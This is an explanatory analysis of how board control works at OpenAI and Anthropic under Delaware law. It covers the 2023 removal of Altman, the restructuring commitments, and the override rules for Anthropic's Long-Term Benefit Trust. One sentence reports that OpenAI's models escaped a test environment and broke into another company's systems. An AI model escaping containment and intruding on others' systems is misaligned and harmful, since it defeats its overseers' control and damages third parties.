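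The evidence of deception was fairly weak. Bäcker had asked in an email to have Grauman on "bod", the board's mailing list, and the trial judge misread this as a request to put him on the board. The justices said they might have reversed if the finding had depended on that email alone. They relied most on the request for papers, because Bäcker knew that the board would never consider them and that Grauman would lose his job.

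Anderson also had some warning. Shortly before the meeting, the company's lawyer told the Bäckers that Anderson would not attend unless they signed the original resolutions. They did not reply, and he attended anyway. The same lawyer had wrongly told Altos that only the board or a stockholder vote could fill its seat. In fact, the charter let the holders of its class of stock fill the seat by unanimous written consent. If they had done so, the Bäckers would have faced a 2–2 board.

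### When directors may surprise each other

*Bäcker* does not ban surprises at board meetings. Under *Klaassen*, directors need no notice of a regular meeting or its agenda unless the company's own rules require it. Special meetings do require notice, and a misleading notice can invalidate what the board does there. The Bäckers needed the director they were misleading to form a quorum, whereas Allegro's four directors could form one without Klaassen.

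Silence is safer than a false statement, but not completely safe. The trial judge in *Bäcker* thought Palisades would have had a weaker case if the Bäckers had only plotted in secret, but the justices wrote that a deceptive omission can be enough. A director who answers a direct question about the agenda with "everything is fine" has probably been deceptive enough for a court to act.

A director who discovers a trick during a meeting risks losing the claim by staying, because earlier decisions excused the deception if its victim took part throughout. The Bäckers raised this defence against Anderson only after the trial, so the court refused to consider it. The safest course is to object on the record, decline to take part and sue within days.

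### When there are no stockholders

Like stockholders in other corporations, members of a nonstock corporation can sue under section 225. Section 215(d) also lets any member ask the court to order an overdue election. Directors can sue under section 225 too, including a director whom the rest of the board claims to have removed.

In many charities the directors are the only members. If they all accept a change to the board, or the losing side agrees to leave, nobody inside the organisation is likely to challenge it.

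The state attorney general fills part of this gap. A charity's assets are for the public's benefit, and by long tradition the attorney general represents the public by making sure directors use them for the charity's purpose. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but often negotiates instead, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did over OpenAI's restructuring. Anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian for a charitable nonstock corporation must send Delaware's attorney general a copy of the filing within a week.

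This oversight mainly concerns a charity's purpose and money. If a charity's directors add two friends to the board without breaking any rule or diverting assets, an attorney general has much less reason to act than a stockholder would in an ordinary company.

Donors, employees and the public generally cannot sue over who sits on a charity's board. Giving money to a charity or working for it does not make someone a member unless the charter or bylaws provide for it. Without membership, these groups cannot demand records under section 220, force an election or have a judge review a director's removal. Employees who own shares in a business the charity controls have stockholders' rights in that business, but not in the charity.

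The exceptions are narrow. A donor may be able to enforce written conditions on a gift, an employee can enforce an employment contract, and courts sometimes let a person with a special interest in a charity sue. These claims rarely give a judge a reason to reinstate a director. Anyone else can send evidence to the attorney general, who generally doesn't have to act on it.

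## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the limits added since

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed the other two from the board and fired one of them, Sam Altman, as chief executive. Five days later, Altman was running the company again, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to resign.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware nonstock corporation. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2023 it controlled the for-profit business behind ChatGPT, so a majority of its small board could decide who ran both, and investors had no vote.

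### Two sets of rules for the same people

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's charity regulator, includes its charter of December 2015 and its bylaws of January 2016. Under those bylaws, the directors are the corporation's only members, and their membership starts and ends with their time on the board. They make some decisions as members and others as a board, and the rules for acting without a meeting differ between the two roles.

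| Decision | Who makes it | By written consent | At a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing directors, setting the number of seats, amending the bylaws | The directors as members | Signatures from a majority of all members, with no notice | A majority of those present, after notice |
| Firing the chief executive | The directors as a board | Signatures from every director | A majority of those present, after notice |

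The members can remove a director without cause and set the number of seats from one to seven. Any two directors can call a special meeting. Each director must get 48 hours' notice by phone or email, but the notice does not have to state the meeting's purpose. A majority of the directors in office is a quorum.

The two rules on written consent follow the DGCL. Section 141(f) requires every director to sign a board's written consent. Section 141(j) applies that rule to nonstock corporations unless the charter provides otherwise, and OpenAI's original charter did not. Section 228 lets members act by written consent if the number who sign would be enough to pass the action at a meeting where every member was present and voted.

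*Non-profit motives*, a press account of the crisis, reports that a majority of the directors could add or remove board members. This matches the bylaws, which let a majority do so by written consent. But a majority could not fire the chief executive by written consent while Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were still directors, because both would have had to sign.

Four directors could get around this in two steps, without warning anyone. Acting as members, they could sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. The four would then be the whole board and could immediately fire Altman by signing a unanimous consent.

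The rules may have changed by 2023. The board began that year with nine directors, two more than the 2016 bylaws allow, so the members had presumably amended the bylaws. The charter had changed too, since *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a statement of purpose that is not in the 2015 version.

The original 2015 charter also states that the corporation "shall not have any members". Because the charter outranks the bylaws, Altman's lawyers could have argued that the directors had no power to act as members. The bylaws let the board itself remove a director only if the charter permits it, and the charter doesn't mention removal, so on that argument no one could have removed a director. A judge would probably have rejected it, because someone has to elect the directors and by default the DGCL treats whoever does so as the members.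 But that is an inference, and it assumes the clause was still in the charter in 2023.

### From nine directors to three

Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director to stay on the board through all of these changes.

| When | Who left | Who joined | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2023 | Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd resigned | Nobody | 6 |
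| November 17, 2023 | The other four removed Altman and Brockman | Nobody | 4 |
| Late November 2023 | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever resigned under an agreement | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | 3 |
| March 2024 | Nobody | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo | 7 |

Three resignations earlier in 2023 made the November vote possible by shrinking the board from nine members to six. Removing a director by written consent takes five signatures on a nine-member board but only four on a six-member board, and Altman had four opponents. The three directors had left for their own reasons and the remaining directors had not replaced them, but nobody had shrunk the board to win a vote.

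A full board might still have removed Altman. Zilis, who considered him a friend, testified in 2026 that several incidents had made her worry about his candour. One was a proposal that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale (Local News Matters, 2026). Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in Helion and did not vote, but Zilis thought the deal was out of line with the others the board had considered.

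### Was the removal of Altman and Brockman lawful?

The four directors who voted for the removals were D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The bylaws gave them the power to remove the other two directors from the board and to fire Altman as an officer. Whether they used that power correctly depends on what they signed and when they signed it.

Brockman chaired the board, but according to Fortune (2023) he did not know about the meeting at which the other four directors fired Altman. They removed Brockman from the board shortly afterwards. If the four decided to fire Altman at that meeting, they broke the notice rule, because Brockman was still a director. If they had already signed the two consents, they used the meeting only to tell Altman.

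Even a breach would probably not have helped Altman for long. Under the *Moelis* test, the firing would probably have been only voidable, because the four could have lawfully reached the same result by repeating the vote two days later.

The equitable check is harder to apply because *Blasius* and *Coster* protect voters from directors, and at OpenAI these were the same people. Removing Altman and Brockman cut the electorate from six to four, but the bylaws let a majority of the members do this, and a majority does not obstruct an election by outvoting a minority. The analysis would have been different if only three directors had opposed Altman and they had added two allies to the board before the vote.

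*Schnell* may still apply, because it forbids the unfair use of any legal power, whoever holds the votes. In a charity, a judge would probably ask whether the directors had acted for its purpose or for themselves. This too is inference, because none of the main cases on board contests involves a charity whose directors elect each other. Secrecy alone would probably not have been enough to invalidate the action of OpenAI's four directors, because they had a quorum without the people they surprised, unlike the founder's side in *Bäcker*.

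The evidence about the four directors' purpose mostly favours them. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about the problem for about a year, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one of the directors who voted to fire him described a "toxic culture of lying". This testimony came from people who had fallen out with Altman, but the directors did not need to prove misconduct, because judges normally defer to a board that loses confidence in its chief executive.

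### The replacement of the directors who removed them

The four directors could legally have kept Altman out. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, unless the board resigned and brought the two men back. Sutskever, one of the four, also signed. Fortune noted that the investors had little formal say, but that Microsoft could withhold the computing power OpenAI's technology ran on.

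Under the agreement that ended the crisis, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders joined him: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. The new directors commissioned an investigation.

Toner and McCauley legally resigned, though Fortune's (2026) description of them as "ousted" is fair in practice. The board had four members at that point, so removing either of them would have taken three signatures, and Sutskever and D'Angelo had only two.

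The agreement passes the first check fairly easily. Under the 2016 bylaws, directors may resign at any time and members fill the vacancies. If the four directors elected Taylor and Summers before anyone resigned, the process was ordinary. If three of them resigned first, D'Angelo was briefly the only member and could still have elected the new directors by himself. For most other business, he would probably have lacked a quorum, as George Farley did at Applied Energetics, because bylaws cannot lower a board's quorum below a third of its seats.

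A court can review a resignation under section 225, and a director who resigned because of fraud or duress might get the seat back. The pressure on OpenAI's directors probably would not count as duress, since employees are generally free to quit and Microsoft was free to hire them. *Coster* deals with directors who coerce voters, which is different from staff and business partners putting pressure on directors.

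The choice of successors seems easier to challenge than the resignations, because directors who elect a successor are using a power they hold for the charity. If the directors had sold their seats, or given them to people they expected to ignore the mission, they would have breached their duty of loyalty. Giving up seats to stop the staff from leaving is much easier to defend, and a judge would probably have left that decision to the directors.

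### Who could have gone to court

Altman and Brockman could have sued under section 225 in November 2023, since both had a claim to a seat, but they had no need to once employees and Microsoft had taken their side. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could have tried to argue that their resignations were invalid, but they had agreed to resign. The only other potential challengers were the attorneys general of Delaware and California, since employees and donors generally cannot sue over a charity's board.

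Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit, not that it had replaced its directors unlawfully. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his money had come with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

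Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. They had heard testimony about the 2023 firing but did not decide whether the board changes were lawful.

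### Did the new board rescue OpenAI or defeat its oversight?

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, mention AI safety as the reason people gave for the firing. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused it. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

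People who think the settlement saved OpenAI can argue that, by November 21, the directors' realistic alternative was to keep control of a company that most of its staff would have left. The same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, without a charity controlling it. The departing directors also won concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and there was an outside investigation into what had happened. The old board had handled the firing badly, giving almost no explanation and apparently not preparing for the reaction. Some witnesses in 2026 blamed bad legal advice, but Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, found experts who thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

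Critics answer that the nonprofit existed so that its directors could overrule people with money at stake. When the directors first used that power against the chief executive, most of them lost their seats within days. The deal that reinstated him also put Taylor and Summers on the board, and they then oversaw the investigation into him. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported them.

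The rescue argument gives the directors a good reason to settle on November 21, once the staff were about to leave, but it does not show that they were wrong to fire Altman on November 17. It also assumes the critics' main point, that the directors could use their legal power only as long as employees and Microsoft put up with it. Better bylaws would not have changed that, but the directors might have if they had explained the firing better on the first day.

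### Keeping the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business and would run charitable programmes instead. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's attorney general, said the board had decided to keep control after talking to civic leaders and to both attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives more of the credit to prompting from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. As the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, Jennings was acting for all of humanity. (Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank in the *Moelis* case.)

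OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to give the nonprofit strong voting rights. In February 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was considering them as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights protect the mission from investors, but also protect whoever sits on the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

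The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, the Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides that while the Foundation holds this stock, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Nobody else can win control by adding seats to the company's board, because the Foundation would fill those too.

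Other stockholders have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that under the company's charter, stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match equity and the Foundation votes against a removal, the other stockholders hold 74% of the votes and need about 90% of those to succeed, which they could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so this power is mainly a way to punish individual directors.

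The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. These bear most directly on who controls the company:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
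- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the directors' papers.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management. The company's board decides who counts as independent.
- Within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.

### Nearly the same board twice

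When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids fragmented governance.

The overlap between the two boards makes the Foundation's power to remove directors much weaker than it looks, since most of the people who hold it would be removing themselves. Directors who sit on both boards owe undivided loyalty to the mission when acting for the Foundation, but must weigh it against stockholders' interests when acting for the company. They must take annual training on this. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock will chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

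In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both of its boards. Because they sit on both, they did not help meet the condition about a second separate director. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) connects their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers.

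That September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

If Christiano serves only on the Foundation's board, his appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that at least two directors serve only there within a year. California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors from that time had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. He does count if it means anyone who is a director at the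 deadline. The second reading seems more sensible, because a newcomer with no history at the company is at least as independent as a director who has just left its board.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for delays to models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But in September Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The group also could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee about the earlier security failures that led up to the break-in.

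### Firing the chief executive now

The restructuring may also have made Altman harder to remove. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an expert witness for Musk testified that firing the chief executive now takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

In May 2026 the company had six nonemployee directors, so four could fire Altman and three could save him. Vélez and Vince raised the number to eight, if nobody left. It then takes six votes to fire him, and three can still save him. (The 2023 firing would have passed a test like this. The board had three directors who did not work for OpenAI, and all three voted for it.)

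The Foundation can get around the two-thirds rule because it can replace the company's directors at any time. Suppose five of the eight nonemployee directors want to fire Altman and three do not. The five are one vote short on the company's board. But if Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, agree with them, they have seven of that board's 11 votes, normally enough to replace the three. Without those two seats, the five would have five of nine votes, a majority of one. Each Foundation-only director therefore has more influence than one seat in 11 suggests.

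### What it would take to change these terms

The protections are in several documents, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Change | Who must agree | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the Class N rights in the company's charter | The company's board, its stockholders and the Foundation | 21 days, if the change is material |
| Changing the company's mission | The company's board, its stockholders and the Foundation | 21 days |
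| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Presumably 21 days, as a change of control |
| Ending the agreement with California | The Foundation and the attorney general | The attorney general must consent |
| Replacing the Foundation's own directors | The Foundation's directors | None required |

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or to create most other kinds of stock that carry votes on directors. This blocks the method UIP's directors used against Marion Coster.

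California's attorney general gets three weeks' notice of a change the Foundation wants and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but cannot veto the change. To stop it, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the directors were breaching the agreement or their duty to the charity. This is still an improvement on 2023, when neither California nor Delaware had any right to advance notice, because three weeks is long enough to ask for an injunction.

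The Foundation's own board is the weakest point. If it still follows the 2016 rules, a bare majority of its directors can remove the others by written consent, without notice or a reason, and then choose their successors. That would change who controls the Class N stock without changing the stock itself. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which should cover new bylaws but may not cover new directors.

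A stock market listing would put more pressure on these terms. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive a listing. The California agreement doesn't end them when the company goes public, but it leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N stock. Most of the commitments about control last only while the Foundation holds that stock.

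## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: who can change its power over the board

At OpenAI, one nonprofit board appoints all of the company's directors and chooses its own successors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, the seven co-founders control nearly every other stockholder vote through a single share, and employees hold stock with votes on a few matters. These rights all depend on documents that can be amended, and Anthropic has rewritten its charter several times since it created the Trust in 2023.

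### The 2023 design

A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can vote them out, and most people buy shares to make money. Anthropic responded in 2023 by creating what it called "a different kind of stockholder". Five trustees with no financial interest in the company would hold the Class T stock and use it to elect and remove some directors. Anthropic wanted them to deal with rare, extreme questions rather than intervene in ordinary business. One such question was whether its managers had good reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it.

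Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson ran charitable organisations. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research institute, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the Trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a purpose trust, which means that its trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of serving particular beneficiaries. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, although it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

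The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The right to elect a third was due to begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company met the fundraising condition first, and the Trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes before the trustees could elect a majority of the board.

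Morley and his colleagues describe three ways to make a change that materially affects the Trust's rights:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree to it;
- the trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough supermajority of the stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense because once the trustees choose most of the directors, the two groups are no longer independent of each other, and the stockholders would have no say in a deal between them. The power of a stockholder supermajority to act alone, which Anthropic called a "failsafe", has caused most of the argument about the Trust.

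### The thresholds in the earlier charters

Neither 2023 account gave the size of the supermajority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 blog post, quotes the requirement from the charter, which the post's writer obtained from the State of Delaware. The charter set two alternative requirements, and both became harder to meet a year after the Trust gained its third seat.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
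|---|---|---|
| Approval class by class | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| Approval by everyone together | 75% of the voting power | 85% of the voting power |

The combined vote excluded the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held no voting shares.

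If the seven founders held equal stakes, four of them could approve a change for their class before November 2025, and six were needed afterwards. Starting in November 2025, anyone with more than 15% of the voting power could block a change under the combined vote.

A charter amendment that changed the Trust's rights also needed approval from 75% of the board, or four of five directors. This protected the Trust very little while it had elected only one director, because the other four could approve an amendment without that director's vote. Once the Trust could elect three directors, the other two needed votes from two of those three to approve one.

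Another clause in the charter is hard to reconcile with these thresholds. The Class T stock would last until the Trust agreed to convert it into ordinary stock, and until then the company could not take away its holder's powers. The 2024 post says this reading "seems crazy" because it would make the supermajority useless.

Section 242(b)(2) supports the clause, though. The right to elect directors is the main special right of the Class T stock, so the statute should give the Trust, as the only Class T holder, a separate vote on any amendment that weakens that right. A stockholder supermajority therefore probably could not remove the right by charter amendment alone. It would also need a way to make the trustees consent or to replace them, which would most naturally be in the trust agreement.

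loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post published under a pseudonym, comes to the same conclusion about the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026. Converting the Class T stock still took the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, and no clause let stockholders override the Trust. The post infers that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public on October 7, 2026.

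The main versions of the charter compare as follows.

| Charter | Directors the Trust elects | Changing the Trust's rights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of five, rising to three | The stockholder thresholds above, plus 75% of the board |
| March 2025 | Three of five | The same stockholder thresholds |
| September 2026 | Four of seven | Converting the Class T stock needs the Trust's consent and several class votes |
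| November 2026, for the public offering | A majority of the authorised seats | A new structure, in which founders and employees have special votes |

By March 2025 the charter also had a rule that some board decisions could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the directors in office. Three Trust directors on a board of five would make up 60%, just short of that threshold. A private agreement with investors listed the decisions. The September 2026 charter no longer had this rule, although loops thinks the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

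### Five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before such an offering, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, one vote per share |
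| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust, which has one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the founders, which has one share | General matters and the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

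Only Class A and Class N stock carry a right to the company's profits. This structure does not include the preferred stock whose votes mattered under the earlier charters, so the old class-by-class thresholds could not have continued in the same form.

The Trust's right now covers a majority of the *authorised* seats, so it grows with the board.

The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give away that equity without losing control of the vote.

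*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. The number needed falls as founders leave. The share ends only when fewer than three of them have belonged to the holding company for 90 days, so two of three remaining founders could in principle direct 50.1% of the vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. If the public split 60–40, the share's votes would too, and the public's choice would win.

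The two special shares have different functions, and their percentages should not be added together. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders and the Trust can together elect every director. The Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences the company mainly through the directors it chooses.

### Staggered terms, if the founders leave

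According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an October 2026 Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups of similar size when the Class F share ends, and directors will serve three-year terms. On a board of seven, each group would presumably have two or three directors.

The staggered terms would add little protection while the Trust still elects a majority. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share could win only the other three of the seven seats, whether those seats came up for election together or over three years. The staggered terms would matter much more if the Class T stock had also ended, because the buyer could then contest every seat but would need two annual elections to win a majority.

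Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its public benefit purpose obtains the Class T stock. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on that purpose. These provisions are a weaker safeguard than the Trust because they set out what directors must consider but do not determine who serves on the board.

The switch to staggered terms could also cost the trustees some control over the directors they appoint, just as they become the most powerful holders in the company. Stockholders normally can't remove directors on a classified board without cause, so if the Trust's directors have staggered terms, the charter needs to preserve the Trust's power to do so.

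### Can the founders and employees override the Trust?

Accounts of the override differ, partly because they cover different versions of the rules. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers described an override by a supermajority of all stockholders. The post by loops concerned a charter that Anthropic replaced weeks later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing for the public offering and concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

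The filing's description of the employee stock is consistent with his conclusion. Class E has no vote on general matters, and Popular AI describes the votes it does have as covering "specified protections". A company has little reason to create such a class unless some important change requires its approval. That vote would protect the Trust from the founders acting alone, but founders and employees together could override the Trust's objections.

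A charter can probably avoid the Trust's own class vote under section 242(b)(2) by making the Class T right conditional from the start. If the charter provides that the right ends when certain other classes vote to end it, that vote carries out the charter rather than amending it. A trust agreement that requires the trustees to consent after such a vote could have the same effect.

The founders and employees can probably override the Trust, but only on matters where the documents give Class E a vote. Mowshowitz's statement is a commentator's summary, so anyone relying on it should check the charter and trust agreement for how large a majority of Class E the founders need and whether employees keep their votes after they leave or are dismissed. If departing employees lose their votes, managers could change the electorate by dismissing people.

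Ordinary investors have lost influence under the new structure. If the old combined threshold of 85% still applied, investors could not reach it without the founders, because all Class A votes together come to only 49.9%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

### Four changes and whose consent they need

| Change | Who must agree | What the Trust can do about it |
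|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the board from seven seats to nine | The board, and also the founders' company if the charter fixes the number | Rely on its directors, who can outvote the rest if its seats are full |
| Removing a Trust-elected director without cause | The Trust alone | Decide |
| Converting the Class T stock | The Trust and several classes of stock, under the September 2026 charter | Refuse, unless the founders and employees can override it |
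| Amending the trust agreement | The trustees and the stockholders, or a stockholder supermajority alone, under the 2023 design | Refuse, unless the supermajority acts |

The directors can usually enlarge the board themselves unless the charter fixes the number of seats. If it does, the founders' 50.1% would by default be enough to approve a charter amendment that the directors proposed. The Trust has no vote as a stockholder on such general matters, and enlarging the board would not reduce its right to a majority of the seats.

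If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the Trust would elect five directors. It would gain one of the two new seats, and the founders would fill the other, assuming they control the rest of the general vote. Growing to eight seats would help the Trust more, because a majority of eight is also five, so the Trust would get the only new seat. Board-packing of the kind Atlas and Liquid Audio tried therefore cannot give the founders a majority of the seats at Anthropic, but they could temporarily have a majority of the directors in office, depending on the order in which the seats are filled.

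**Removing a director.** The Trust can remove the directors it elected and choose new ones. The founders cannot remove those directors merely because they disagree with how the directors vote. Unless the charter says otherwise, the founders may be able to use their share to remove one for serious misconduct such as theft, because section 141(k) reserves only removal *without* cause to the class that elected the director. The Trust would still choose the successor, so this would be a poor way to take control.

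**Converting the Class T stock.** If the Trust agrees, conversion requires only the stockholder votes specified in the charter. If the Trust refuses, conversion requires the override. This is the most complete of the four changes because, although the trustees could remain in office, a Trust without its special stock would have no more power over the board than any other holder.

**Amending the trust agreement** may be the least visible of the four. An amendment could leave the Class T stock and the charter as they were but change who the trustees are or how they vote. In 2023 Morley and his colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the company's agreements with the Trust all used the same amendment procedures. That was good drafting, because otherwise people who wanted to weaken the Trust could have amended whichever document had the lowest threshold. The public offering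 changed the stock whose votes those procedures counted, so the agreement needed to change along with the charter.

The 2023 agreement also let the company, and groups of stockholders that had held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust. This is different from the power to change it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its terms, so someone else must be able to. Critics at first feared that enforcement was another way to control the Trust. It is dangerous mainly if the terms are so vague that the company could accuse trustees of breaking them whenever it disliked their choices.

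### One empty seat

Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust elected, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. According to loops, the seven seats then stood as follows.

| Who elects the seats | Directors |
|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

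(Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not state who had elected him. The post places him with the Trust by elimination.)

The Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had elected only three, so the board could split 3–3. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive had an extra vote to break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With the support of the two other directors not elected by the Trust, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have approved the issue of stock that the charter had already authorised, even if all three of the Trust's directors voted against it.

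He could not have used the extra vote to save his own job, because of the conflict, but he would not have needed it. A motion to dismiss him would have failed on a 3–3 tie, whereas a full Trust group of four directors could have passed it 4–3.

The vacancy also mattered for the quorum, because a seven-seat board by default needs four directors for a valid meeting. Four Trust-elected directors could meet without the other three, as four of OpenAI's directors could in 2023, but three could not meet on their own.

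Enlarging the board during the vacancy would have been worse for the Trust. If the board had grown to nine and the stockholders had filled their new seat first, the Trust's directors would have been outnumbered 4–3 until the Trust filled its two empty seats.

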